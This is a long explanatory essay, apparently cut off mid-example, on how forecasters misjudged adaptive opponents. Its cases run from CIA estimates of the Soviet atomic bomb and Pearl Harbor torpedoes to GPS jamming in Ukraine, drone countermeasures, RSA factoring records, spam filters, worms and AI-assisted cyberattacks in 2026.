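| June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these reports. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum from the agency's director to President Truman, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a bomb was "remotely possible". The intelligence branches of the State Department, the Army, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission had agreed.

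ORE repeated the 1953 date three weeks after the test (Burr 2009, *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*). By then other officials were analysing radioactive dust that an Air Force plane had collected over the North Pacific. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, later argued that the estimate had been wrong by only a "few months". That is roughly true of the earliest date, but the test came 46 months before the date his agency had called most probable.

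Many of ORE's analysts were physicists and engineers from the wartime American bomb project, and they had hoped to follow Soviet work through published papers. Soviet secrecy soon made this impossible, so they estimated progress from industrial capacity and raw materials instead. Uranium seemed to provide the most reliable figures. The United States controlled nearly all high-grade ore, which is at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1–2%. The Americans and British also took control of supplies in other countries and restricted exports of processing equipment.

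ORE then assumed that these countermeasures were working. But from 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts didn't know about, and the ore, though poor by American standards, was good enough for a bomb.

The analysts did have indirect evidence of a large programme. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant had started making very pure calcium. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, so every four days it shipped about as much as American industry made in a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in extracting uranium metal from ore, and the quantity was enough for as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. In June 1947 ORE acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but it reasoned that the Soviets lacked the ore to run them. It estimated that they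 had about 500 tons of uranium oxide and another 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve, and concluded that the programme was going badly.

ORE's own figures don't support this very well. At 60 tons a month, those supplies would have lasted more than three years. A shortage of that kind might limit how many bombs the Soviets could build, but it is weak evidence about when they would finish the first. Better evidence of a serious programme came in July 1947, when a source at Bitterfeld supplied shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, near Moscow. A team of German scientists was producing uranium there. The CIA later tested samples and confirmed that the calcium was suitable. ORE's next estimate nevertheless gave a later date for the first bomb.

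Steury also criticises the analysts for basing their Soviet timetable on the American project. That timetable left out whatever the Soviets gained from spies, published American reports and German scientists, and from knowing that a bomb would work. As late as July 1950, months after the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to passing on bomb secrets, ORE believed that spying on the American project had not helped the Soviets.

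The timetable was better than this criticism suggests. The Americans took 31 months to get from their first reactor, in December 1942, to their first test. In June 1947 ORE thought the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, and applying the American pace from that month gave a worst-case date of January 1950, which was less than half a year too late. The first Soviet reactor had started up in December 1946, and counting 31 months from then gives a date within a month of the real test. The Soviets' advantages and their poor ore may have roughly cancelled out, or the match may be luck. ORE would have done much better to keep its worst case as its main forecast than to assume that shortages would slow the Soviets down.

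The way ORE worked made the error harder to correct. It wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to the Soviet bomb. The Berlin blockade and the Italian election took up much of its attention. ORE also judged, correctly in Steury's view, that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West, which may have made the date of the bomb seem less urgent. Burr describes its analysts as disengaged from scientific intelligence work, and a committee had criticised the poor coordination of that work months before the test. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, blamed hubris for the neglect of the calcium reports. Steury suggests that analysts trained in science may have been unused to evidence from secret agents.

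These faults cannot be the whole explanation, because forecasters outside ORE made a similar mistake. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted a bomb by January 1951, also mainly because of the supposed uranium shortage. The shared belief in a shortage probably caused the error, and ORE's isolation and lack of attention then kept the office from using better evidence to correct it.

Some officials prepared for an early test rather than rely on the forecast. Lewis Strauss, an atomic energy commissioner, wanted to detect foreign tests to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor", and by spring 1949 the Air Force was routinely monitoring for them. Soviet leaders also underestimated their rival, since they hoped to keep their test secret and did not know that this system existed.

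### Fifty-one forecasts of Soviet forces

Judging whether American officials usually underestimated the Soviet Union requires more than one famous failure like this. In 1974 the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter reported on a larger set of forecasts in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*. He was arguing against a popular theory that American planners regularly overestimated Soviet forces, built too many weapons in response and so drove the arms race. He took 51 predictions from two Defense Secretaries' annual reports to Congress, choosing those that covered deployments the Soviets had not yet visibly begun. Soviet forces exceeded the middle of the Secretary's range in 49 cases and the top of it in 42. On average, the number of missiles grew by at least twice as much as the Secretaries had expected.

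If the forecasts were independent and each was equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of 49 or more being too low would be about one in 1.7 trillion. But they were not independent, because the Secretaries were forecasting the same few programmes year after year. If the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* forecasts tell us about as much about the average error as this number of independent ones:

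$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between forecasts is 0.1, the 51 forecasts are equivalent to 8.5 independent ones. If it is 0.5, they are equivalent to about two, and two independent forecasts would both be too low by chance a quarter of the time. Nobody knows the true correlation, but 0.5 is plausible. Wohlstetter's data are therefore strong evidence that the Secretaries underestimated this particular build-up, but much weaker evidence that American officials habitually underestimated the Soviet Union.

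The repeated underestimates also show that the Secretaries did not raise their forecasts enough. Forecasters who notice that their estimates keep proving too low should raise them until about half are too high. The Secretaries had some excuse, since a forecast that looks several years ahead takes several years to prove wrong, and they would have issued several more by then.

Critics replied in the same issue of *Foreign Policy*. Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, agreed with much of Wohlstetter's argument but recalled a large overestimate. In the early 1960s, US officials once predicted that the Soviets would deploy about 2,000 long-range interceptors for shooting down missiles and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 the Soviets had deployed fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and none that were clearly short-range.

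Nitze thought the forecast was wrong partly because the United States acted on it. The United States put several separately aimed warheads on each missile and added devices to help them get through the expected defences. The Soviets then concluded that their planned interceptors would not work against these missiles and didn't build them. If Nitze was right, the officials had forecast what the Soviets would do if the United States did not respond, and had not simply exaggerated Soviet plans.

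The arms control specialists Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone objected that Wohlstetter had chosen his example selectively. He counted missiles but ignored their quality, although US officials had expected the Soviets to develop multiple warheads sooner than they did. He also left out China. In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that China might test a long-range missile or a space rocket by the end of the year. According to Halperin and Stone, China did not test such a missile until 1973.

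Halperin and Stone thought American errors tended to depend on the stage a weapon had reached. Officials were slow to believe that the Soviet Union could invent something difficult, such as the atomic bomb or the first satellite. Once it had, they were too quick to assume that it could mass-produce the weapon, as in the missile gap of the late 1950s. When mass production did begin, they were surprised by how long it lasted. Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts belong to this last stage. Halperin and Stone were summarizing well-known cases and did not test the pattern, but it fits the Soviet bomb and Wohlstetter's data better than a general tendency to underestimate or overestimate does.

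Forecasters could overestimate and underestimate the same missile. Wohlstetter notes that in the late 1950s, US officials expected too many Soviet intercontinental missiles but underestimated how accurate the first ones would be. They assumed that half the warheads would land outside an 80-square-mile circle around the target. By 1974, the equivalent circle was tenths of a square mile, according to public information.

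### Shallow water at Pearl Harbor

Officials can also count a rival's weapons correctly but misjudge which defences those weapons can get past. In 1941 the US Navy knew Japan had torpedo bombers, but it thought shallow water protected the ships in Pearl Harbor. A torpedo dropped from an aircraft plunges before it levels off, and an ordinary one would hit the bottom in a harbour about 40 feet deep. That February, Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, wrote to Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet there, that a successful drop needed at least 75 feet of water.

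British aircraft had torpedoed three Italian battleships in the harbour at Taranto only three months earlier. In June Stark's office sent Kimmel a correction, explaining that some American and British torpedoes had dived to much less than 75 feet, so the Navy could no longer assume an anchored ship was safe. The letter still described attacks as much more likely in water at least 60 feet deep, and the Navy put no torpedo nets around the battleships.

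Meanwhile, Japanese engineers fitted torpedoes with wooden fins that kept them from diving so deep, and pilots practised dropping them from very low altitude. On 7 December, 40 torpedo bombers attacked the harbour. Their torpedoes capsized the *Oklahoma*. Torpedoes and, to a lesser extent, bombs sank the *West Virginia* and the *California*.

The 75-foot rule described what existing torpedoes could do. The Navy treated it as a fact about the harbour, even though Japan had a strong reason to build a torpedo that worked in shallower water once the American fleet was based there. ORE later made a similar mistake with low-grade uranium, treating a problem that its rival was working on as a fixed limit. The Navy revised its view in June and expected torpedoes to improve, but not enough to work in 40 feet of water. Japan finished adapting before the first attack, so the Navy had no chance to notice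 a falling success rate beforehand.

### How jamming defeated the Excalibur shell

In Ukraine, by contrast, soldiers could watch some of their best weapons lose accuracy over weeks or months. Many of these weapons steer by GPS, the American satellite navigation system. A GPS receiver works out its position by timing radio signals from at least four satellites about 20,000 kilometres away. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*, an article from a London defence institute, explains why these signals are easy to drown out. Engineers measure signal strength in dBm, a scale on which 0 is a thousandth of a watt and every 10 steps up is a tenfold increase. A GPS signal is at about −127 dBm when it reaches the ground. Russia's R-330Zh jammer transmits at about 10 kilowatts, or +70 dBm, and its signal loses up to 126 decibels over 30 kilometres:

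$$70-126=-56\ \text{dBm},\qquad -56-(-127)=71\ \text{dB}\approx 10^{7.1}$$

Even 30 kilometres away, the jammer's signal is more than ten million times stronger than the satellite's.

Encryption prevents a receiver from accepting most counterfeit signals, but it doesn't help if noise drowns out the real ones. Some receivers can block signals from the jammer's direction and keep using satellites elsewhere in the sky, so the jamming side may place several jammers around a target. Guided weapons also carry inertial sensors, which track their own movement without outside signals but are less precise. A JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, can land within about 5 metres of its target with GPS and about 30 metres without it. A powerful jammer is easy to locate and shell, and it can also disrupt the army using it. RUSI reports that Russian forces often accept this.

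Excalibur is an American artillery shell that uses GPS to land within about four metres of its target. Daniel Patt, a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, told a congressional subcommittee in written evidence that the shell hit its target 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% of the time six weeks later (*Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, 2024). He credited the figures to Jack Watling of RUSI. But in spoken evidence the same day, he said the fall took "a few months", according to Defense One's *Today's battles happen at the pace of software* (2024).

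Two months later, *The Washington Post* reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments that gave a lower starting rate. *Kyiv Post* relayed further figures from *The New York Times* on nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023.

| Account | Starting hit rate | Later hit rate | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patt, written | 70% | 6% | Six weeks |
| Patt, spoken, in Defense One | 70% | 6% | A few months |
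| The Washington Post | Over 50% | Under 10% | Several months |
| *The New York Times*, in Kyiv Post | 55% | 6% | January to August 2023 |

In all the accounts the shell became nearly useless, but they differ on how quickly. If the decline was steady, the hit rate halved every 12 days by Patt's written figures and about every nine and a half weeks by the *New York Times* figures. An army that needs three months to update its guidance software could keep up reasonably well with the slower decline but not with the faster one. The slower decline seems more likely, because the accounts based on Ukrainian assessments give more detail about what they measured. The higher starting rate may come from an earlier period.

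The cost figures don't quite match the fall in the success rate either. The *New York Times* reported that the cost of each successful strike rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million, a little over sixfold. A fall from 55% to 6% should have raised the cost about ninefold if the price of a shell stayed the same.

Jamming may not explain all of the misses. The Ukrainian assessors blamed it for the fall, but warned that gunners fired far fewer shells later in the period and that nobody observed where many of them landed. Some guided shells from other countries also became less effective, even though they didn't use GPS. Kyiv Post says crews may also have entered inaccurate coordinates or skipped some of the shell's time-consuming programming.

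Excalibur was also an extreme case. JDAM bombs surprised Russian forces in February 2023, but their hit rate dropped within weeks. In May the manufacturer supplied a version more resistant to jamming, but Russian forces stepped up their jamming, and the hit rate fell to its lowest point in July. It still exceeded 60% for much of the year. Another American bomb, the GBU-39, hit its target nearly 90% of the time after Ukraine received it that November. Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that still worked to become less effective within a year as well.

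A senior US defence official told The Post that the Pentagon had expected Russia to defeat some guided weapons, so the fall in Excalibur's hit rate does not prove that planners were surprised. Patt argued that the Pentagon could not respond fast enough, since major software updates for American weapons can take years. He reported that Ukrainian units with their own programmers got about 50% effectiveness from their drones, while units that had to wait for companies to make changes struggled to reach 20%.

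### How fast drones and defences change

Estimates of how long an advantage lasts in the drone war vary widely. In summer 2025 Samuel Bendett, an American drone analyst, estimated that each cycle of new drones and new defences took two weeks to three months, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. The war correspondent David Kirichenko told CEPA that a few months was typical, though either side might respond within a few weeks by changing radio frequencies. Patt wrote that a Ukrainian radio lasted about three months before Russian jamming forced a change, but Defense One quotes him as saying three weeks.

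This variation depends partly on what has to change. Soldiers can reprogram a radio quickly, whereas new parts take longer to make and distribute. In October 2025 Russian armoured vehicles began advancing under thick winter fog, which blinded the ordinary cameras on most Ukrainian drones. Ukraine started fitting many more drones with thermal cameras, which detect heat through fog. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the month. CEPA credits the cameras for this slowdown. If it is right, the Russian advantage lasted about two months.

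A new class of weapon takes even longer. Defence24's *Race for the skies* dates Ukraine's organised effort to build interceptor drones to a state competition in April 2024, whose basic requirement was to hit targets flying at up to 150 km/h. Developers went well beyond that, and Ukraine eventually stopped about 90% of Russia's propeller-driven Shahed attack drones, which fly at just under 200 km/h. Russia then switched to jet engines. Reuters' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks* reports that Russia launched about 450 drones with speeds of 240 to 500 km/h in June 2026 and about 2,850 in August. Most of Ukraine's interceptors could not catch them.

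The Atlantic Council's *Ukrainian civilians face new threat from Russia's upgraded jet drones* reports that Ukraine's top commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi, warned in early June that Russia wanted jets to make up as much as half of the drones in its bombing campaign. His forecast was accurate, but it gave Ukraine only a few weeks' notice of a problem that took months to solve. When the military tested new interceptors in July, many proved hard to control at high speed and some crashed. In September a senior officer complained publicly that Ukraine had lost the initiative and didn't know what to do about the jets.

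Ukraine's defences improved. Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, puts the share of jet drones shot down at 50–60% during the summer. The figure was 66% in October, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026), and 77.4% (871 of 1,126) in the last full week of November, according to UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*. Muchitsch concludes that Ukraine had already eroded much of the Russian advantage by the time Russian factories had expanded production.

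The number of drones getting through supports a less cheerful conclusion:

| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched per month | Share shot down | Number getting through per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 2,850 | 50–60% | 1,100–1,400 |
| October | About 3,900 | 66% | About 1,300 |
| 22–28 November, scaled to a month | About 4,800 | 77.4% | About 1,100 |

The number of October launches is inferred from the monthly total and the interception rates for fast and slow drones. All the figures come from the Ukrainian military, and one week may not represent all of November. Still, the figures suggest that Russia launched enough extra drones to offset most of Ukraine's improvement in interception. Without that improvement, around 2,000 or more drones a month would now get through, so Ukraine's adaptation was valuable even though the number of successful attacks hardly fell.

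In September Bendett told Reuters that fast, cheap interceptors would eventually wear down the Russian advantage. He was right about the trend, but much of the early defense relied on older equipment. In late October, Ukraine's General Staff said that fighter jets played a significant role in intercepting the jet drones, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*. By then, some of the new interceptors had shot down dozens of jet drones in tests, a small share of the thousands Russia was launching.

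Drones are a poor guide to how fast other weapons change. Submarines and advanced fighter aircraft develop much more slowly, according to a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. Some weapons also go years without an adequate countermeasure. After nearly five years of war, Ukraine still had too few advanced interceptors to stop Russia's ballistic missiles and no cheap substitute for those interceptors.

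## Codes, spam and malware: how attackers on software overtook predictions

Russia took months to put jet engines on its attack drones in large numbers, but someone attacking software can often change a few characters and try again within seconds, with almost no effort. They usually learn at once whether the attempt worked, as when they try a password. Attackers can also study the defence at leisure by buying the same security product as their target or reading the published design of a code. Once one attacker finds a working method, thousands of others can copy it without understanding it.

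Defenders share some of these advantages. A company can send a repair for a flaw to millions of machines overnight, so speed alone doesn't determine whether attackers or defenders gain. Forecasts about software have therefore been wrong in both directions, though the most spectacular error was an underestimate involving a code.

### Forty quadrillion years

In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented RSA, a code in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a private key can read it. The owner chooses two prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *r* with another number, *e*. To encrypt a message *m*, the sender raises it to the power *e*, divides by *r* and sends the remainder. To recover *m*, the owner raises that remainder to the power of a private number *d*, divides by *r* and takes the new remainder. The owner chooses *d* so that *d* × *e*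 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

With *p* = 7 and *q* = 13, for example, *r* is 91 and (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) is 72. If *e* is 5, *d* can be 29. The message 2 is encrypted as 2⁵, or 32. Dividing 32²⁹ by 91 leaves a remainder of 2, the original message. Anyone who can factor 91 can work out *d* and read the message, so the code is secure only if *r* is too large to factor.

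The inventors published a challenge in *Scientific American* that August, with a 129-digit *r* (now known as RSA-129) and a $100 prize for decoding the message. Rivest estimated that factoring even a 125-digit number of this kind would take at least 40 quadrillion years with the best algorithm then known. He assumed a computer that could multiply two such numbers and take the remainder in a billionth of a second.

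In 1994 a team led by four computer scientists factored RSA-129 and recovered the message, "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage". Atkins, Graff and colleagues, in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, tried to reconstruct the 1977 estimate, since Rivest could not remember how he had made it. Forty quadrillion years on his imaginary machine allows this many multiplications:

$$4\times10^{16}\ \text{years}\times3.15\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds per year}\times10^{9}\approx1.3\times10^{33}$$

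The fastest method with a published analysis at the time was probably John Pollard's "rho" method. It needs about 2√*p* steps to find a prime factor *p*, with two multiplications in each step. For a 63-digit prime, that comes to at most

$$2\times2\sqrt{10^{63}}\approx1.3\times10^{32}$$

This is exactly a tenth of the first figure, so Atkins and colleagues suggest that Rivest used the rho method and miscounted the zeros. If so, the correct estimate would have been four quadrillion years, which would have left people about as confident.

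### Dividing up the error

The 1994 team used a newer algorithm, the quadratic sieve. It looks for two numbers, *x* and *y*, whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by *r*. Then *r* divides (*x* − *y*)(*x* + *y*), and there is an even chance that *x* − *y* shares a factor with *r*. With *r* = 91, for instance, 10² leaves a remainder of 9, which is 3², and 10 − 3 = 7 divides 91.

For a 129-digit number, the team had to build *x* and *y* from millions of smaller relations. Computers could search for these separately, so about 600 volunteers ran the search on some 1,600 machines overnight and at weekends, and sent the results over the internet. One company ran the program on a couple of fax machines. After about seven months the team had 8.4 million relations, which a parallel computer combined in 45 hours. The fourth combination gave the factors after the first three failed.

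The team's figures make it possible to separate the effects of algorithms, machines and volunteers:

| Computer and method | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Rivest's imaginary machine, 1977 estimate | 40 quadrillion years |
| The same machine, with the probable slip corrected | 4 quadrillion years |
| The same machine, using the newer elliptic curve method | About two months |
| The same machine, using the quadratic sieve | Less than a day |
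| One good workstation of 1994, using the quadratic sieve | 120 years |
| The volunteers' machines and several parallel computers, using the quadratic sieve | About seven months |

Better algorithms account for a factor of roughly 10¹⁸ in Rivest's error, and the miscounted zero for a factor of ten. Faster machines and volunteers account for none of it, because Rivest had already assumed a computer about 360 times as powerful as the whole 1994 effort, but they explain why the code was broken in 1994. A good minicomputer of 1977 would have needed about 5,000 years to run the quadratic sieve on this number. Faster machines cut that time by a factor of about 40, and dividing the work among volunteers cut it by a further factor of 200. Comparisons between such different computers are very rough, and the team admitted to "energetic handwaving", but no plausible correction would bring the combined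 factor of 8,000 near 10¹⁸.

Rivest's estimate therefore assumed generously fast hardware but allowed for no progress in mathematics. He said it applied to the best algorithm known, and for 1977 it was wrong only by a factor of ten. The mistake was to treat it as a prediction of how long the code would last. Shamir recalled that the inventors were confident nobody would ever recover the message, yet their formal paper, published the next year, already based its estimates on a much faster algorithm. Other experts also expected too little progress. The mathematician Richard Guy wrote in 1976 that he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored 80-digit numbers of no special form before 2000.

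Forecasts that stayed within one algorithm did much better. The running time of the quadratic sieve grows roughly in proportion to

$$L(n)=e^{\sqrt{\ln n\,\ln\ln n}}$$

where *n* is the number to be factored. Scaling up from an earlier 120-digit factorisation predicted about 4,200 mips-years for RSA-129, where a mips-year is a year's work by a computer that executes a million instructions a second. The real total was between 4,000 and 6,000. The same formula gave at least 500,000 mips-years for a 512-bit number (155 digits), a common size for RSA keys at the time. But Atkins and colleagues declined to make a firm prediction, because a newer algorithm, the number field sieve, would probably do better. It did. In 1999 another team used it to factor a 512-bit number in about 8,000 mips-years.

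### The 1024-bit keys

Keys then grew to 1024 bits, a little over 300 digits, and later to 2048. The public factoring record rose slowly. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reports the factoring of a record 829-bit number, which took the equivalent of 2,700 years of computing on a single processor core, spread over tens of thousands of machines.

That record stood until September 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number in about two weeks. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* puts the cost at about $414,000. Lu used the number field sieve again, but moved the heavy computation to graphics chips with the help of AI coding agents. The same month, an Anthropic engineer used the company's AI model Claude to help break an 896-bit challenge.

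A different attack that September mattered more, because it avoided factoring. RSA's private key can also sign documents, and cryptographers had generally assumed that forging a signature was as hard as factoring *r*. Atkins and colleagues had noted in 1994 that nobody had published a faster way to break RSA than factoring, but that nobody had proved factoring was the only way. Nadia Heninger of the University of California San Diego and her colleagues forged signatures for a 1024-bit key using about 1,380 core-years of computing, compared with an estimated 500,000 to a million to factor it, the Russian magazine Хакер reported in *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). Their method came from a 2007 proposal, and they wrote the code without AI.

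The attacker needs temporary access to a device that will apply the private key to numbers the attacker chooses. Most RSA signature systems prevent this by padding each message with fixed data before signing it. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that the new attack takes 2⁹⁰ operations for 2048-bit keys, compared with 2⁶⁵ for 1024-bit keys. The 2048-bit attack is therefore 33 million times as much work, or about 46 billion core-years at the same rate.

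On 6 November Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts including Heninger, had found two further weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA. The first concerns padding, which experts knew made forgery harder, though not by how much. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) explains that if the attacker controls about half or more of the block being signed, padding gives no protection against these mathematical shortcuts. In a closed simulation, the agents' program matched the result of an earlier academic attack, probably the September one, with 3.5 times less computing. If the attacker controls only 32 of the block's 128 bytes, forgery is harder. DeepMind calculates that a second new method is about 1,600 times better than the previous best in this case, but it has not run that attack.

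The other weakness helps someone who wants to break many keys, because much of the factoring work can be done once and reused for every key of the same length. The agents found a way to cut the work for each extra 1024-bit key by a factor of about 30.

Careful users were prepared for both results. The US standards institute NIST had told federal agencies to stop signing with 1024-bit keys after 2013, and almost all modern systems use at least 2048 bits, which DeepMind still considers safe. Cryptographers had learned to retire a key size well before anyone could break it, to allow for better algorithms that nobody can predict. Organisations that kept 1024-bit keys had a smaller safety margin than they thought.

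People can also overestimate code-breakers. In late November 2026 rumours spread that an AI laboratory had broken 2048-bit RSA, and Elon Musk repeated them. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that they did not prove true. Anthropic had found a theoretical weakness in the mathematics behind two newer standards that had no practical effect on keys of the sizes in use. But *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the blogger thezvi, traces official and industry warnings in early December to other, unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Mozilla then announced moves away from P-256, another widely used public-key system. The rumours were wrong about RSA, but people who thought current codes would last for decades also had reason to revise their view.

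### Bill Gates and spam

In January 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos that spam would be solved within two years. He expected better filters and also wanted to deter spammers. One idea was to make the sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each message. If a puzzle took ten seconds, a computer that had been sending a million messages a day could send only 8,640. Another idea was to let recipients charge senders for unwanted mail.

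Neither charge came into general use, and much of either would have fallen on the owners of the hijacked computers that spammers were increasingly using to send mail. That left the filters, which learned to recognise words typical of spam. Spammers misspelled those words and added paragraphs of innocent text. By 2006, when most of the world's email was spam, they were also putting their messages inside pictures that the filters could not read.

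Filters also gave spammers a reason to send more email. If a filter improves from stopping 90% of spam to stopping 99%, a spammer needs ten times as many messages to reach the same number of people. Total spam is therefore a poor measure of whether filters work. Russia similarly responded to Ukraine's improving air defences by launching more jet drones, but each drone is expensive, while an extra million emails cost a spammer very little.

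Gates was roughly right about the direction of spam in people's inboxes, but about a decade too early. Google said in 2015 that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox, and filters had made bulk advertising a minor nuisance for most users. Filters did much less against phishing, in which fraudulent messages are written to trick a particular person into giving up a password. Phishing is still one of four routes through which 88% of incidents at large organisations began, according to the annual report of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which ITPro summarised in *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*.

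### Defences for image classifiers

Researchers who tried to protect image classifiers, programs that label pictures, mostly had to imagine their attackers, whereas spam filters faced real ones every day. By 2014, researchers knew that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture. They published many defences, often with impressive scores, but had usually measured those scores against attacks that predated the defence.

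In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed new attacks tailored to each of nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. They defeated six completely and one partly. Two years later Florian Tramèr and three colleagues got past 13 more, even though the inventors of those defences had tried tailored attacks on their own work.

The original scores were accurate for the attacks the inventors had tried. As forecasts, though, they assumed that attacks would not change once someone had studied the defences. Athalye's group gave their attackers full knowledge of each defence, which a real attacker might lack, so their results describe a bad case, not necessarily a typical one. The two defences that survived in 2018 both trained the classifier on pictures altered to fool it, so attacks had already shaped their design.

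### How defenders made worms rare

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Halstead and Righetti (2026) report in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that from 1998 to 2005 individual hackers regularly released worms that infected from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Someone extrapolating from those years would have expected worse worms as more computers came online and attackers learned from each other.

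Instead, better security made such attacks much harder, and states have carried out the major ones since. Software companies began to install security fixes automatically and to block unsolicited connections unless the user allowed them. These changes worked partly because they closed off a whole route of attack, whereas a spam filter has to judge each message. They also protected users who would never have changed the settings themselves.

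Worms had become harder to make, but they were still possible. Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle to making one is finding what they call an elite exploit, a way to take control of widely used software that lets a worm spread without anyone clicking on anything. The US National Security Agency had secretly developed some of these. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published them, and other attackers soon built them into two worms, WannaCry in May and NotPetya in June. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

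Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. An accidental off switch in WannaCry's code stopped it after seven hours, and they think a worst-case version of either worm could have caused around $100 billion of damage. So the low number of worms after 2005 was good evidence that few people could build one, but a poor guide to what would happen if the missing ingredient became public. AI could also supply that ingredient, though the median expert in their 2025 survey did not expect this until 2031.

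### The attacks of autumn 2026

AI did help attackers in autumn 2026, but mostly with much simpler work. The NCSC said in November that it had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes attackers using autonomous programs that defenders had built to test their own networks. The programs look for systems exposed to the internet, then quickly try easily guessed passwords. Some attacks led to break-ins and others disrupted services. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* adds that attackers ran these programs on cheap open AI models or on access bought from illegal resellers.

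The NCSC judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Many came from maintenance that organisations had put off for years, and ordinary precautions still worked. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that a coming rise in incidents was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", as ITPro reported in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

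A forecast can fail even when the attack is familiar. Suppose a company has one badly protected server, which someone probes once every 20 years on average. Leaving it unfixed may look reasonable, and ten quiet years will seem to confirm the decision. If automation makes probing a hundred times more frequent, the average wait falls to about ten weeks. The company knew about the weakness and the method of attack, and its only mistake was assuming that attackers would keep probing at the same rate.

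The size of the increase is harder to determine because the NCSC's most recent annual figures, which include 80 nationally significant incidents, stop at the end of August 2026, just before the rise began. Its finding that nothing was new also covers only the incidents it had seen, in which attackers relied on cheap models and free tools. During the same months, developers were running their own more capable systems and finding new weaknesses, including the two in 1024-bit RSA, but attackers were not running those systems. The developers published some of these findings and kept others private, while officials and companies urged users to move to newer codes.

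## Risk models with a fixed opponent and with one that responds

The company that left one server badly protected made a static forecast without any formal analysis. A formal analysis can also assume a fixed opponent, and the calculations may make that assumption harder to notice. Critics found it in the US government's first national assessment of bioterrorism risk.

*Probabilistic risk assessment* multiplies the probabilities of events along a chain by the harm at the end of it. Engineers developed the method for systems such as nuclear reactors, and they often draw the chains as an *event tree*, which branches wherever something might or might not happen. Suppose a reactor's main cooling pump fails once in 100 years on average, and the backup fails to start one time in 50. They fail together about once in 5,000 years. If that would do $10 billion of damage, the expected loss is $2 million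 a year. Even in engineering, an average like this is not enough for a risk-averse decision-maker, as Paté-Cornell (2025) points out in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*. But at least installing a better backup pump doesn't make the main pump fail in some new way.

Analysts of terrorism often use the same kind of product:

$$\text{Risk}=P(\text{attack})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{attack})\times\text{consequences}$$

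In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used an event tree with 18 stages to rank 28 biological agents that terrorists might release. Experts supplied a probability for each choice the terrorists would make. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council advised DHS not to base decisions on the results until it had corrected the method. Some of the faults were ordinary ones. DHS had miscalculated the expected number of attacks, and it published only relative risks, so readers could not tell how large any of the risks was.

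The committee's main objection was that the probability of a terrorist's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the committee's report, adds that the experts' probabilities for terrorist decisions didn't depend on how much harm each attack would do. DHS had also treated the defenders' choices as random events.

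### Two targets

A small example shows why this matters. One attack is coming. It will cost 100 if it hits target A and 80 if it hits target B. Experts give A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, so the expected loss is

$$0.8\times100+0.2\times80=96$$

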